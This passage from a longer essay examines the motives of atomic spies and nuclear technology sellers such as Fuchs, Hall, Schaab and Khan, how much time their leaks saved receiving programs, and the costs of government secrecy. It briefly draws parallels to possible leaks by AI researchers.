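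The dispute over how much the Pakistani state knew about Khan's exports makes it harder to judge how far money explains them. If generals approved a sale, Khan may have thought he was serving his country even while he took a share. He probably began as a patriot who also wanted recognition, and the money came later, once he controlled something other governments would pay for.

### The engineers who sold to Iraq

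Money is the obvious explanation for the Germans who helped Iraq. Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab had all worked on centrifuges at MAN, a Munich engineering company that developed them for Urenco's German partner. In the late 1980s Iraq was trying to build centrifuges and was buying machine tools from a small German company, H&H Metalform, which put the Iraqis in touch with the specialists. Stemmler and Busse went to Baghdad in 1988 and supplied drawings and advice based on older Urenco machines. Schaab, an expert in carbon fibre, followed in 1989 with classified documents on a more advanced machine. His own company then made about twenty rotors, the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges, and he helped the Iraqis get a test centrifuge running.

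By most accounts, Iraq paid Schaab tens of thousands of dollars for the documents and considerably more for the rotors. It is uncertain how much each of the three earned in total. The documents sold for a tiny fraction of what Urenco's partners had spent developing the machine, but Schaab did not have to recover that cost. He only had to decide whether the money was worth the risk, which may have seemed small in 1989.

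In 1993 a German court gave Schaab only a suspended sentence for exporting the rotors without a licence. The court did not know about the secret documents, which came to light after Iraq handed a large store of weapons papers to international inspectors in 1995. Schaab fled to Brazil, where police arrested him in 1996. In 1998 Brazil's Supreme Court refused to extradite him because it considered passing a state secret to a foreign government a political crime. That was an odd description of what Schaab did, since he had sent an invoice for it. He then returned to Germany, where a Munich court convicted him of treason in 1999 and sentenced him to five years, with credit for his time in custody in Brazil. There appears to be no record of a comparable sentence against Stemmler or Busse.

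Pride may have been part of the motive, since an engineer whose employer no longer had much use for him could be an important guest in Baghdad. But none of the three left a political explanation like those of Fuchs and Hall, and they had no evident attachment to Iraq.

### Why they continued

Soviet officers knew that a volunteer might change his mind, and money was one way to hold him. Fuchs was hard to hold this way. According to a Soviet military intelligence report, he received no regular pay but did not turn down occasional gifts of money. In February 1945 he refused $1,000 from his courier, Harry Gold. He did ask that Soviet troops find the Gestapo's file on him when they reached Kiel and Berlin, and destroy it before anyone else saw it.

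In September 1947 a Soviet officer in London again tried to give Fuchs money. He mentioned the rising cost of living and Fuchs's father and sick brother, then handed him £200 in two packets. Fuchs said he had read in the case of Alan Nunn May that Soviet officers always offered money to their foreign sources "so as to morally bind them" to go on working. He said he would take it to prove his loyalty, but gave half back because people might notice if he had so much. At his trial the judge said he could only assume that Fuchs had not spied "for gain", according to Papers Past's *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*. The judge was broadly right, even though Fuchs had kept £100.

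Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist in Cambridge who gave the Soviets American reports, took offence when they once paid him more than his expenses. David and Ruth Greenglass were happy to receive what Gold described as a considerable sum. Russell McNutt, the engineer who supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant, declined to move there, although Moscow had no agent on the site. He had a comfortable flat in New York and had put $20,000 into a summer hotel. His superiors in Moscow proposed to make up his lost income and appeal to his sense of duty, but he stayed in New York.

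Family and friends helped too. Fuchs's sister, Kristel Heineman, took messages for him and let him meet Gold at her house near Boston. Gold brought sweets for her children and tried to visit when her husband was out. Ruth Greenglass brought her husband the first request from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Sax, who had suggested handing over Hall's report, according to the KGB file, later travelled to New Mexico to collect more. He copied Hall's notes in milk onto a newspaper and burned the originals. Relatives have a natural excuse to visit. Involving them also makes it harder for a spy to stop, because a confession may send them to prison. David Greenglass confessed anyway, and his testimony helped to convict his sister and her husband, whom the United States executed in 1953.

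In 1946, a year before he took the £100, Fuchs was still spying because he wanted to. The Soviets had suspended most of their meetings after a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada, and had lost track of him. By his own account, he went to the agreed meeting place in London and found nobody there. He could have let the matter drop, but he asked German communists to put him back in touch.

### What a larger count can tell

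A few famous cases are a poor basis for a general rule. Katherine Herbig's 2008 report, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covers 173 Americans who spied, using a US Defense Personnel Security Research Center database with cases starting in 1947. Money was the most common motive among those who began in the 1980s. Among those who began after 1990, it was divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause. About two-thirds of the later group volunteered, and about 80 per cent received no payment. Some of the unpaid spies had hoped for money, but the authorities caught them before it arrived.

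The nuclear cases fit the pattern of volunteering fairly well, since Fuchs, Hall and Khan all made the first approach. A security service that watches only for foreign recruiters would therefore miss many of the people it is looking for.

But the database includes only people who were caught or publicly identified, and detection depends partly on motive. A spy who takes money may spend it conspicuously, and one who belongs to a party may appear on a membership list. Someone who takes no money, joins nothing and acts once is much harder to find, so the database probably undercounts such people. Confession matters as well. Fuchs confessed and went to prison. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him, and American prosecutors never charged him, because the evidence against him was also in the secret cables. If Fuchs had kept quiet, historians might not have read about either of them until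 the 1990s.

The database also lacks a comparison group. It shows how many spies had divided loyalties but omits people with divided loyalties who never spied, and at Los Alamos they evidently far outnumbered those who did. Researchers who surveyed Russian scientists after the Soviet collapse avoided part of this problem by asking them what they would be willing to do.

### Motives that AI researchers could share

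Nobody has a comparable database for AI, so most of what follows about secret transfers is conjecture. There is better evidence that the motives exist.

The fear that one party will control a powerful technology is well documented. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk that the company's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", meaning that one person or group would control an AI able to do most human work. Their concern resembled Hall's, but they could act on it lawfully by starting a rival company. If a government put all advanced work into one closed project, that option would disappear, and some researchers might then reason as Hall did. This is a guess, but merging rival projects could create a motive for leaks as well as remove one.

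Many software developers believe in openness, and several companies publish their model weights. That belief can lead to leaks. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. The person's reasons never became public, so the case proves that such a leak can happen but is little evidence of the motive. A believer in openness would also have no reason to give the material secretly to one government, since publishing it would serve the principle better.

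National loyalty is a plausible motive because many AI researchers work outside the countries where they grew up, though this is evidence of opportunity, not disloyalty. American prosecutors have brought cases against AI staff with links to Chinese companies, but it is hard to tell loyalty to a country from the wish to found a business there. Nationality would have been a bad guide in the older cases too. Hall was an American, Schaab was a German betraying German secrets, and Fuchs spied for a country where he had never lived. The Soviet Union had admirers among educated people in many countries, and no government today has a following quite like that among AI researchers.

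Pay is a reason to change employers. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure that Meta disputed. Salaries near that scale probably make a secret sale less attractive to the best-known researchers, who can earn more legally. They do less to deter a technician, a contractor or someone who has just lost a job, and the engineers who went to Baghdad were more like these people than like Altman's staff.

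## What the receiving country still had to work out, and how much time it saved

Soviet intelligence had descriptions of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. Iran bought centrifuge drawings in the late 1980s and first announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactor fuel. Both countries still had to build factories, train staff and work out why machines failed. The people who brought them know-how let them skip some of this work or do it faster.

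Any figure for the time saved depends on guessing when the program would have succeeded without the scientist who brought the knowledge. Historians can ask the people who worked on the program, but those people have reputations to protect. Historians can also compare it with a program in a similar country that had no such help, but no two programs had the same money, industry and urgency. A third method is to estimate how long each task would have taken, though this means guessing what people would have tried next.

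Adding up the time saved on each task tends to exaggerate the total saving, because a program works on many tasks at once. If a country gets a bomb design two years early but needs another three years to make plutonium, it may not finish any sooner.

### Estimates for the Soviet bomb

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and three years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1950s, estimated one to two years. Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had urged Stalin in 1942 to start a bomb program, gave a similar figure. In 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that Klaus Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage,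 which would make the saving roughly two or three years.

These figures are close together, but all of them are estimates. Dean and the committee's staff had no access to Soviet records. Flerov worked on the program, but he was one of the scientists whose achievement would look smaller if the spies had contributed a lot. Holloway had the best evidence and no such stake, so his date probably deserves the most weight.

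A CIA forecast from July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, suggests a bigger saving. It gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The analysts did not know about Fuchs, so they were in effect guessing how long the Soviets would take without him, and their forecast implies that he and the other spies saved about four years. But much of their error probably came from knowing very little about Soviet factories and uranium mines.

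In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. This test is the closest thing to direct evidence for Holloway's date, but it is hard to interpret because building the copy taught the designers a lot and also took up much of their time. Without the copy, they might have needed longer to develop their own bomb, but they could also have started on it sooner.

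A shortage of uranium limited how much time any design could save. In 1945 the Soviet Union had so little that its scientists searched occupied Germany for more. They found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a warehouse, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the program, later said that this had saved about a year. By his estimate, the find saved nearly as much time as Dean's lower figure for all the spies together. The first large plutonium reactor did not start up until June 1948, and even with a good design, the bomb could not be built until there was plutonium for it.

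The spies may have saved the Soviets the most time by warning them about a problem they could not yet have discovered themselves. Los Alamos learned that a gun would not work with plutonium only when it received samples from a reactor. Soviet physicists had no comparable samples until the late 1940s. Without a warning, they might still have been designing a plutonium gun when their reactor was running in 1948, and only then have started on implosion. Because Fuchs and Theodore Hall had described implosion in 1945, the Soviets could develop it while they were still building the reactor.

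The historian of science Michael Gordin is more sceptical, arguing in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the Soviets had to check the stolen data so carefully that they lost most of the time it saved them. He thinks the data mainly helped by reducing uncertainty. Kurchatov could commit scarce uranium and thousands of workers to one approach because he had good reason to think it would succeed.

Gordin's argument works well for measurements but less well for choices. If a physicist has to repeat a measurement before anyone will rely on it, having the answer in advance saves him very little time. But someone who knows which of five methods succeeded can skip the other four, though he still has to make that one work. Less uncertainty also tends to save time, since managers who trust a design can order equipment for it before the last experiment is finished. A saving of one to two years therefore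 seems reasonable, and three is possible.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the Smyth Report, which made public some of the information about the atomic bomb that had been secret. The Princeton physicist Henry Smyth wrote the report. By early 1946 a Soviet publisher had printed some 30,000 copies of a Russian translation.

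Smyth was careful about technical details but open about which methods the project chose. His chapter on using magnets to separate uranium, online as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, describes how physicists in California and at Princeton considered many schemes and found three promising. Within months they were putting by far the most effort into one, a machine called the calutron. A foreign scientist could not have built a calutron from this chapter, but he could see which idea to try first. Smyth treated the other enrichment methods and the reactors the same way.

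Smyth wrote much less about the plutonium bomb. As Dennis points out, readers could learn a good deal about producing uranium-235 and assembling it into a weapon, but little about the chemistry and machining of plutonium, which were among the project's real secrets. Smyth did not mention implosion at all, so the spies' reports on it kept their value after August 1945. Fuchs had also passed information about gaseous diffusion from New York. His technical data on the process were not made public, but the general outline was within about a year, which reduced the time that having it early could save.

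The most useful fact was that a bomb was possible, which everyone knew after Hiroshima without needing a report. American leaders had spent about two years setting up committees to find out whether one was feasible, and no later government had to repeat that work.

Public information also stayed useful for decades. In the 1980s Iraq drew on it to build calutrons, which the United States had given up as a way to make bomb uranium soon after the war. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they expected it to start where other countries had left off rather than repeat the Manhattan Project. Calutrons were a slow way to get a bomb. After a year of operation, the wartime American plant had produced enough uranium for only one bomb, and Iraq did not have enough for one when the Gulf War stopped its program in 1991.

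### The skill that documents lacked

Neither Smyth nor Fuchs could put everything a bomb designer knew on paper. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed American designers. They argued that designers depend on judgement, which they learn from older colleagues and from test results. If every country stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire and die, and a later generation would still have the drawings but would partly have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that most countries after the United States took longer to build their first bomb, although they started with more information.

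Few people had this judgement. According to Dennis, an American weapons laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. Computer simulations of explosions did not replace them. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the simulations rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction.

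The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed worked on advanced weapons, where a small change could ruin the result. A country that wants one crude bomb can leave wide margins, so it needs less judgement than the designers at Los Alamos did in 1970. The interviews are therefore better evidence about keeping a modern arsenal than about building a first bomb.

The American laboratory at Livermore, California, comes closer to an experiment on how much written records help. The government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing.

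Dennis takes the Livermore failures as proof that good scientists with all the documents can still fail for lack of experience, but they are slightly weaker evidence than that, because the designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques. They would very likely have succeeded if they had copied a Los Alamos bomb. The failures do show that documents quickly lose value when a program departs from the design they describe, which a receiving program often has to do because it lacks the same materials or machines.

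The Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's papers, took four years from the summer of 1945 to build a bomb. Britain had Fuchs in person but took nearly six from its decision in January 1947, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not decisive. According to Dennis, both countries had trouble copying the bomb from the Trinity test. Soviet engineers had to create a nuclear industry and work out for themselves many practices that the Americans already used. The British had been at Los Alamos, but they worried that their bomb might arm itself by accident and ended up with a slightly different design.

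The comparison between the Soviet and British programs is too rough to show that having the person made no difference. Stalin gave his program priority for labour and materials, used prisoners to build its sites, and treated it as an emergency. Attlee's government was nearly bankrupt and gave its program far less. The Soviet Union also had documents from several other spies, while Britain had 18 more people from Los Alamos. We can conclude only that money and urgency can outweigh the advantage of having people who have done the work before.

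Pakistan received an even better set of documents than the Soviet Union. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. This is hard to check without Pakistani records, and the uranium could have been valuable insurance even if Pakistan's own bomb came no sooner.

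Some of the missing skill was ordinary. Iran had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, but many of its machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Gholam-Reza Aghazadeh, the head of its atomic energy organization, said that they "turned to powder". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how the engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat to upset the balance. An experienced technician from another program could have told them at the start to wear fabric gloves. The mistake destroyed a number of machines and probably delayed the work by some weeks.

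The usual reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that missing skill slows a weapons program but does not stop it. Dennis calls it a "show slower". People can acquire the skill through repeated failure if they have enough time, money and materials. They may also have learned much of it elsewhere. Many American physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby, so they arrived at the Manhattan Project already able to solder, read circuit diagrams and find a faulty valve.

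Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work but often trained their first generation of scientists abroad. South Africa, which later built several bombs and dismantled them, sent students to universities and laboratories in Europe and America from the 1960s. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what they learned was for peaceful purposes, but they came home with experience of running a nuclear laboratory, which civilian and weapons programs both need.

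### Union Carbide's estimates for centrifuges

For centrifuges, there are estimates of time saved that someone made in advance, before any carrier's influence could colour them.

In 1960 and 1964, Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long different types of country would need to build a small, secret centrifuge plant that could enrich uranium for a bomb. Only the 1964 study separates countries that knew about American work from those that did not. The figures come from declassified documents obtained by the National Security Archive.

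| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without US knowledge | 1964, with US knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden or West Germany | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | About 6.5 years | About 9 years, with some imported equipment | About 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | About 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

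In the 1964 study, American knowledge saved an advanced country about three years and an intermediate one about two. A country with little industry could not succeed without that knowledge, so the time saved could not be calculated. Such a country also needed advisers and equipment, and the study does not separate the contributions of knowledge, advisers and equipment. Pakistan was one of the study's examples in this group.

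The estimate for industrial countries without American help rose from five years in the 1960 study to eight in the 1964 study, which is surprising because Union Carbide had made rapid progress in the meantime. Perhaps the analysts had come to appreciate the difficulties. Or perhaps the analysts assumed in 1960 that these countries would have the information that was already public, in which case that estimate should be compared with the 1964 one for countries with American knowledge, which is also five years. The published summaries do not show which explanation is correct.

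Union Carbide itself worked much faster. In 1960 its analysts had warned that nobody seemed to have run even two centrifuges connected to each other. The company then gave the problem to a team of no more than 15 people, who started from Gernot Zippe's Soviet design. Within 15 months they had learned to make every component themselves and were running a cascade.

A working cascade is far from a plant that can supply a bomb, so the 15 months do not refute the estimate of five years. The team also had help from American suppliers and workshops. But a government could hide a team of only 15 people in almost any engineering company, and they would cost far less than the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

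### How many countries managed without help

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. The state would not need materials that other governments could realistically withhold, and the work would be hard to detect. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The machine had hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary workshops had improved a great deal, and Kemp thinks the technical barrier had mostly disappeared by the 1980s.

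Reports of Kemp's work give different totals. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, a 2014 interview, Kemp speaks of 21 programs. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and little technology. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that 13 of the 20 states had no outside help.

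These numbers probably count different things. If one country had two programs, there would be 21 programs in twenty countries. A country can also build centrifuges with a small team and simple tools but still get some advice from abroad, which would explain why one total is 14 and the other 13. In an earlier article, which Wellerstein quotes, Kemp refers to "at least twenty countries" that had built or acquired centrifuges, so that total includes countries that got theirs from someone else. On any of these counts, about two-thirds of the programs managed with little or no help.

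However, a country that had "no outside help" could still have benefited from what a carrier brought out of a shared program. Zippe's progress reports from Virginia were public, and Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists used the specifications in one of them. A country could start from such a report without stealing anything or getting help from any government. Kemp's history therefore suggests that carriers mattered less after 1960 partly because one of them had already made the basic design available to everyone.

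*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, takes the opposite view of the countries that caused most concern, arguing that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on buying from abroad. All four did buy heavily, but a government may buy parts because it cannot make them, or because it is in a hurry and someone is offering to sell. Kemp was also writing about a basic machine, and these countries mostly tried to build more complicated ones.

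Jenkins adds that Kemp thinks secrecy and export controls have some use. They force a country to develop everything at home and spend time on faults that a supplier could have explained, and they make the best centrifuges harder to build. Kemp's view is therefore fairly close to Dennis's, since both expect a determined country to succeed, but late.

### Similar designs in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

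Abdul Qadeer Khan's designs reached several countries, so we should be able to compare the results. The dates in the table are based largely on what the governments announced or admitted, and the earliest are approximate.

| Country | Centrifuge designs arrived | First enriched uranium | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1974–75 | 1978, in a small quantity | Weapons-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s; nuclear tests in 1998 |
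| Iran | About 1987 | Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2002; reactor-grade uranium in 2006 | A large enrichment program |
| Libya | Mid-1990s | None, by its own account | Gave up the program in 2003 |
| North Korea | 1990s | Unknown | Showed visiting Americans an enrichment plant in 2010 |

Pakistan, which Union Carbide had put among the countries with little industry, needed about eight or nine years to make enough uranium for a bomb. That is close to the 1964 estimate for such a country if it had advisers, American knowledge and imported equipment. Khan supplied European rather than American knowledge, and he knew where to buy the equipment. One correct forecast does not prove much, but it supports the idea that Pakistan succeeded because it had a complete package of expertise and equipment, and would not have started without it.

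The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan may actually have slowed Pakistan down. Before Pakistan adopted Khan's design, its engineers had meant to build a simple centrifuge with a single short cylinder. Khan's design joined several cylinders into a longer one, which produces more but has to pass through speeds at which vibration can destroy it. Urenco had abandoned the design before he took it, the drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and nobody in Pakistan knew why the designers had made their choices. Pakistan had to change its enrichment plans to suit the new machine. Kemp estimates that the machine took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple machines that countries developed themselves.

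If Montgomery is right, the stolen design slowed Pakistan down. The comparison is not quite fair to Khan, though. Many of the countries in Kemp's average had far more industry than Pakistan did in 1975, so Pakistan might well have needed more than two years even for a simple machine. Simple machines also enrich less, so Pakistan would have needed more of them. Khan also brought the project money and political attention that a less famous engineer with a more sensible design might not have attracted. But Montgomery has a good point about the choice of design. A country with a stolen design is tempted to build what the original owner wanted, and Urenco wanted machines that could compete commercially.

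Iran began its centrifuge effort in the late 1980s with know-how from Khan's network, according to Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges*. It received a design that Pakistan had already struggled with, along with some used and broken parts. Pakistan's engineers could ask Khan questions in person, but he was only a seller to Iran, whose engineers had to learn for themselves details such as the need to wear gloves. Iran's engineers recognized that the machine was poor but did not test one of a new design until 2009, according to Montgomery.

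Technical trouble explains only part of Iran's nineteen years. The country was at war with Iraq until 1988 and short of money afterwards. It also suspended enrichment for much of the period between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. Pakistan had a neighboring enemy with a working bomb and treated its centrifuge program as urgent. A government with less urgency will take longer with the same drawings, so the extra years are not evidence of how good the drawings were.

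Libya had the worst result even though Khan's network made it the best offer, apparently a complete system that ranged from centrifuges to the machining of bomb parts. Dennis doubts that anybody in Libya could have used it, and points out that Muammar Gaddafi often bought advanced weapons his own forces could not operate. Libya would have depended on the network for every skill it lacked, and the network could have sold it defective equipment without Libya noticing. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn’t have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how", though by then he had an interest in making his exports look harmless.

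It is also uncertain how badly Libya wanted a bomb. Montgomery suggests that its program may have been partly a bargaining chip, which would explain why so much of the equipment stayed in its crates. Kemp puts more emphasis on Libya's institutions. He thinks the hard part of a centrifuge program today is knowing how to run research and development, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, are the cases where a state's own politics and bureaucracy seem to have held it back.

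North Korea handled Khan's technology better. It chose the more advanced of the two Pakistani machines and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. The designs did not speed up its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium from a reactor, but they later helped it build more bombs.

All four countries gained something from the designs, but how much depended on what they already had, which makes it hard to say who benefits most from a carrier. Union Carbide expected the weakest countries to gain the most, since they could not start without help. Montgomery argues that the countries that look for help are often the least able to use it. Both can be true, as in Libya, which needed Khan the most but could do the least with what he sold.

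### Why later projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programs were slower than earlier ones, although the spread of knowledge and better tools might be expected to speed them up. He reported this in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an article drawn from his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one after 1970, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average. He counted Iran as undecided.

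Hymans blames bad management. Scientists work well when they can set their own standards and report failures honestly. In many of the later countries, the ruler interfered, promised impossible dates and promoted people for loyalty, so good scientists left or stopped telling the truth. Foreign help can make this worse. A leader who thinks he can buy a bomb has less reason to let his own scientists work without interference, and a manager who has bought a design may keep defending it long after his engineers want to change it.

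Management is probably only part of the explanation. The early projects mostly belonged to countries with strong industry or good science, and several of those countries could work more or less openly. Later projects had to hide from inspectors, evade export controls and sometimes repair damage from air raids or sabotage. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, for instance, Iraq turned to enrichment and had to start again in secret. With only seventeen projects in the comparison, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

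Transfers from one government to another had mixed results too. Montgomery cites the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who counted at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. Kroenig thinks such help makes a country more likely to get the bomb. Montgomery thinks the help has had limited success, partly because of poor oversight and the type of government.

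Kemp's claim that almost anyone can build a centrifuge is compatible with Hymans's findings because the two counted different things. Kemp counted countries that developed a centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, which did so independently and never built a weapon. Hymans counted countries that set out to build a bomb, including Libya, which could not run the machines it had bought. No one can calculate how much time Khan saved Libya, because it never built a bomb.

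## How governments tried to keep know-how in, and what it cost

### Compartments at the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments partly to limit what a spy or a careless talker could give away. He also thought this made scientists work faster, because people who knew only their own job could not take an interest in one another's problems.

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that Groves used secrecy against Congress and the American press as much as against the Soviet Union. Groves worried that if members of Congress found out how much he was spending, they might cut off the money or put him through hostile inquiries after the war. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee looked for waste in war spending, asked about a huge construction site at Hanford, in Washington State. He dropped the matter when the secretary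 of war asked him to, and got a full account of the project only after he became president in April 1945. Government censors also asked newspaper editors to print nothing about atomic energy, and most complied.

Groves largely kept the project secret at home. Most of Congress and the public first heard of it after Hiroshima, and historians have found no German or Japanese spy inside it. Only the Soviet Union had good sources there. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, and had not set out to find disloyal people. This was a convenient claim by then, but it fits the way his staff accepted British clearances without checking them.

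Restricting what workers knew also made the work more dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, so they did not know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. A physicist visiting from Los Alamos noticed the danger in how they were storing it, and Robert Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain it. Oppenheimer told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material behaved, and the Army agreed to let him tell them.

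Feynman recalled that the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos weren't told at first what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, by Feynman's count, compared with three in the previous nine months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and some of the improvement must have come from changes the group also made to its methods.

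Oppenheimer had already persuaded Groves to let scientists inside the Los Alamos fence discuss their work fairly freely. That probably helped them solve implosion in time, but it also let Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall learn about implosion.

### Cutting off the partners

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the joint laboratory in Montreal, was the first atomic spy to be publicly exposed. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that identified him. May was still in Canada, but the authorities let him fly to London later that month and had him watched. British officers waited near the British Museum in October to catch him meeting a Soviet contact, but neither man came. The police arrested him in March 1946, and in May a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Soviets had given him $200 and some whisky, and he said he had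 acted for the safety of mankind.

Congress was writing a law on atomic energy when news of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which the committee rewrote as a section on "control". Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, nearly all information about making bombs or fissile material was automatically secret from the moment anyone produced it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be executed. American officials could no longer share it with any other country, including Britain.

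Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that full cooperation would continue after the war, but the American copy of that agreement was misfiled. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. When Churchill showed it to McMahon in 1952, McMahon said there would have been no McMahon Act if he had known of it. He may have said this out of politeness, since the spy scandal had made any sharing unpopular. Still, by keeping Congress uninformed, Groves helped to break an American promise.

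The cut-off slowed Britain but did not stop it, because the scientists who came home from Los Alamos rebuilt much of the work from memory. Britain also had a claim to half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans needed. In January 1948 it let the United States have most of the ore for two years and gave up its right to veto the use of the bomb. In return it got a limited exchange of information that excluded weapons. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

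The Act probably limited what Fuchs could tell the Soviets, a benefit its drafters could not have known about. He was by then at Harwell and still in touch with the Soviets, but the Americans were no longer telling the British how their new weapons worked. He could pass on what he remembered from Los Alamos and what Britain discovered for itself, but much less about American work after 1946.

The effect of Nunn May's exposure on international control is harder to judge. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed a shared program for the whole world, in which a United Nations authority would own uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe suggest in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the exposure made such an arrangement less likely. It did make it harder for American politicians to argue for trusting the Soviet Union. But the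 plan would very likely have failed even without the spy scandal, because Stalin already had a bomb program and was most unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around his country, and the Americans meant to keep their own bombs until the controls were working.

### Classifying a technology that was already abroad

American officials first tried to stop the spread of centrifuges in 1954. Brazil wanted to buy three small ones from a West German firm, but the Allied authorities who still supervised German industry refused permission at Washington's request. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) reports that Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation ended.

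By 1960 Gernot Zippe had shown the Americans a much better centrifuge, and the United States wanted West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their work on the technology. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, thought this was a mistake. He warned in a letter that secrecy would slow useful work, and that German companies might decide the Americans only wanted to protect their own sales of reactor fuel and tell both governments to "go to hell". He preferred an enrichment plant under international control, or a joint European program. His superiors had already decided in favour of classification.

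An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960. The Germans were more willing to classify their centrifuge work than the team had expected, but each government's decision depended on the others. Under German law, Bonn could not classify the work if the British or the Dutch left theirs open. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch program, pointed out that the Germans had already published much about how gas flows in a centrifuge and how to connect the machines. He thought secrecy might still help because nobody had published the practical know-how needed to build them. His reasoning was sensible, since a newcomer would still have to learn that know-how by trial and error.

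In August the American officials explained the plan to a committee of Congress. One senator asked how secret a machine could be if the Russians had it. Charles Sullivan of the State Department replied that the aim was to classify "any further developments". The German scientist Wilhelm Groth, visiting Washington the next month, said it was a "bit late" for state secrecy, which he thought would discourage investment but might help a little.

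The informal agreement that followed was still in place in 1965, according to the National Security Archive, but the Germans strongly opposed formalizing it. The United States cleared very few of its own citizens for centrifuge work. Burr gives two figures, 495 and 600, for the number who had held a clearance by the end of 1966, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons.

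Classification kept later centrifuge designs out of the open literature, which is partly why Abdul Qadeer Khan had to steal them. It could not prevent the theft once his employer let him see documents he had no clearance for. Zippe's reports had already been published and could not be recalled, and an American task force admitted around 1967 that a country might make "significant progress" from unclassified information alone.

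The campaign also had drawbacks. Readers around the world learned from press leaks about the negotiations that there was a cheap new way to make bomb material. American companies such as General Electric and Dow Chemical had wanted to develop centrifuges openly, but the Atomic Energy Commission later restricted their access to its latest data.

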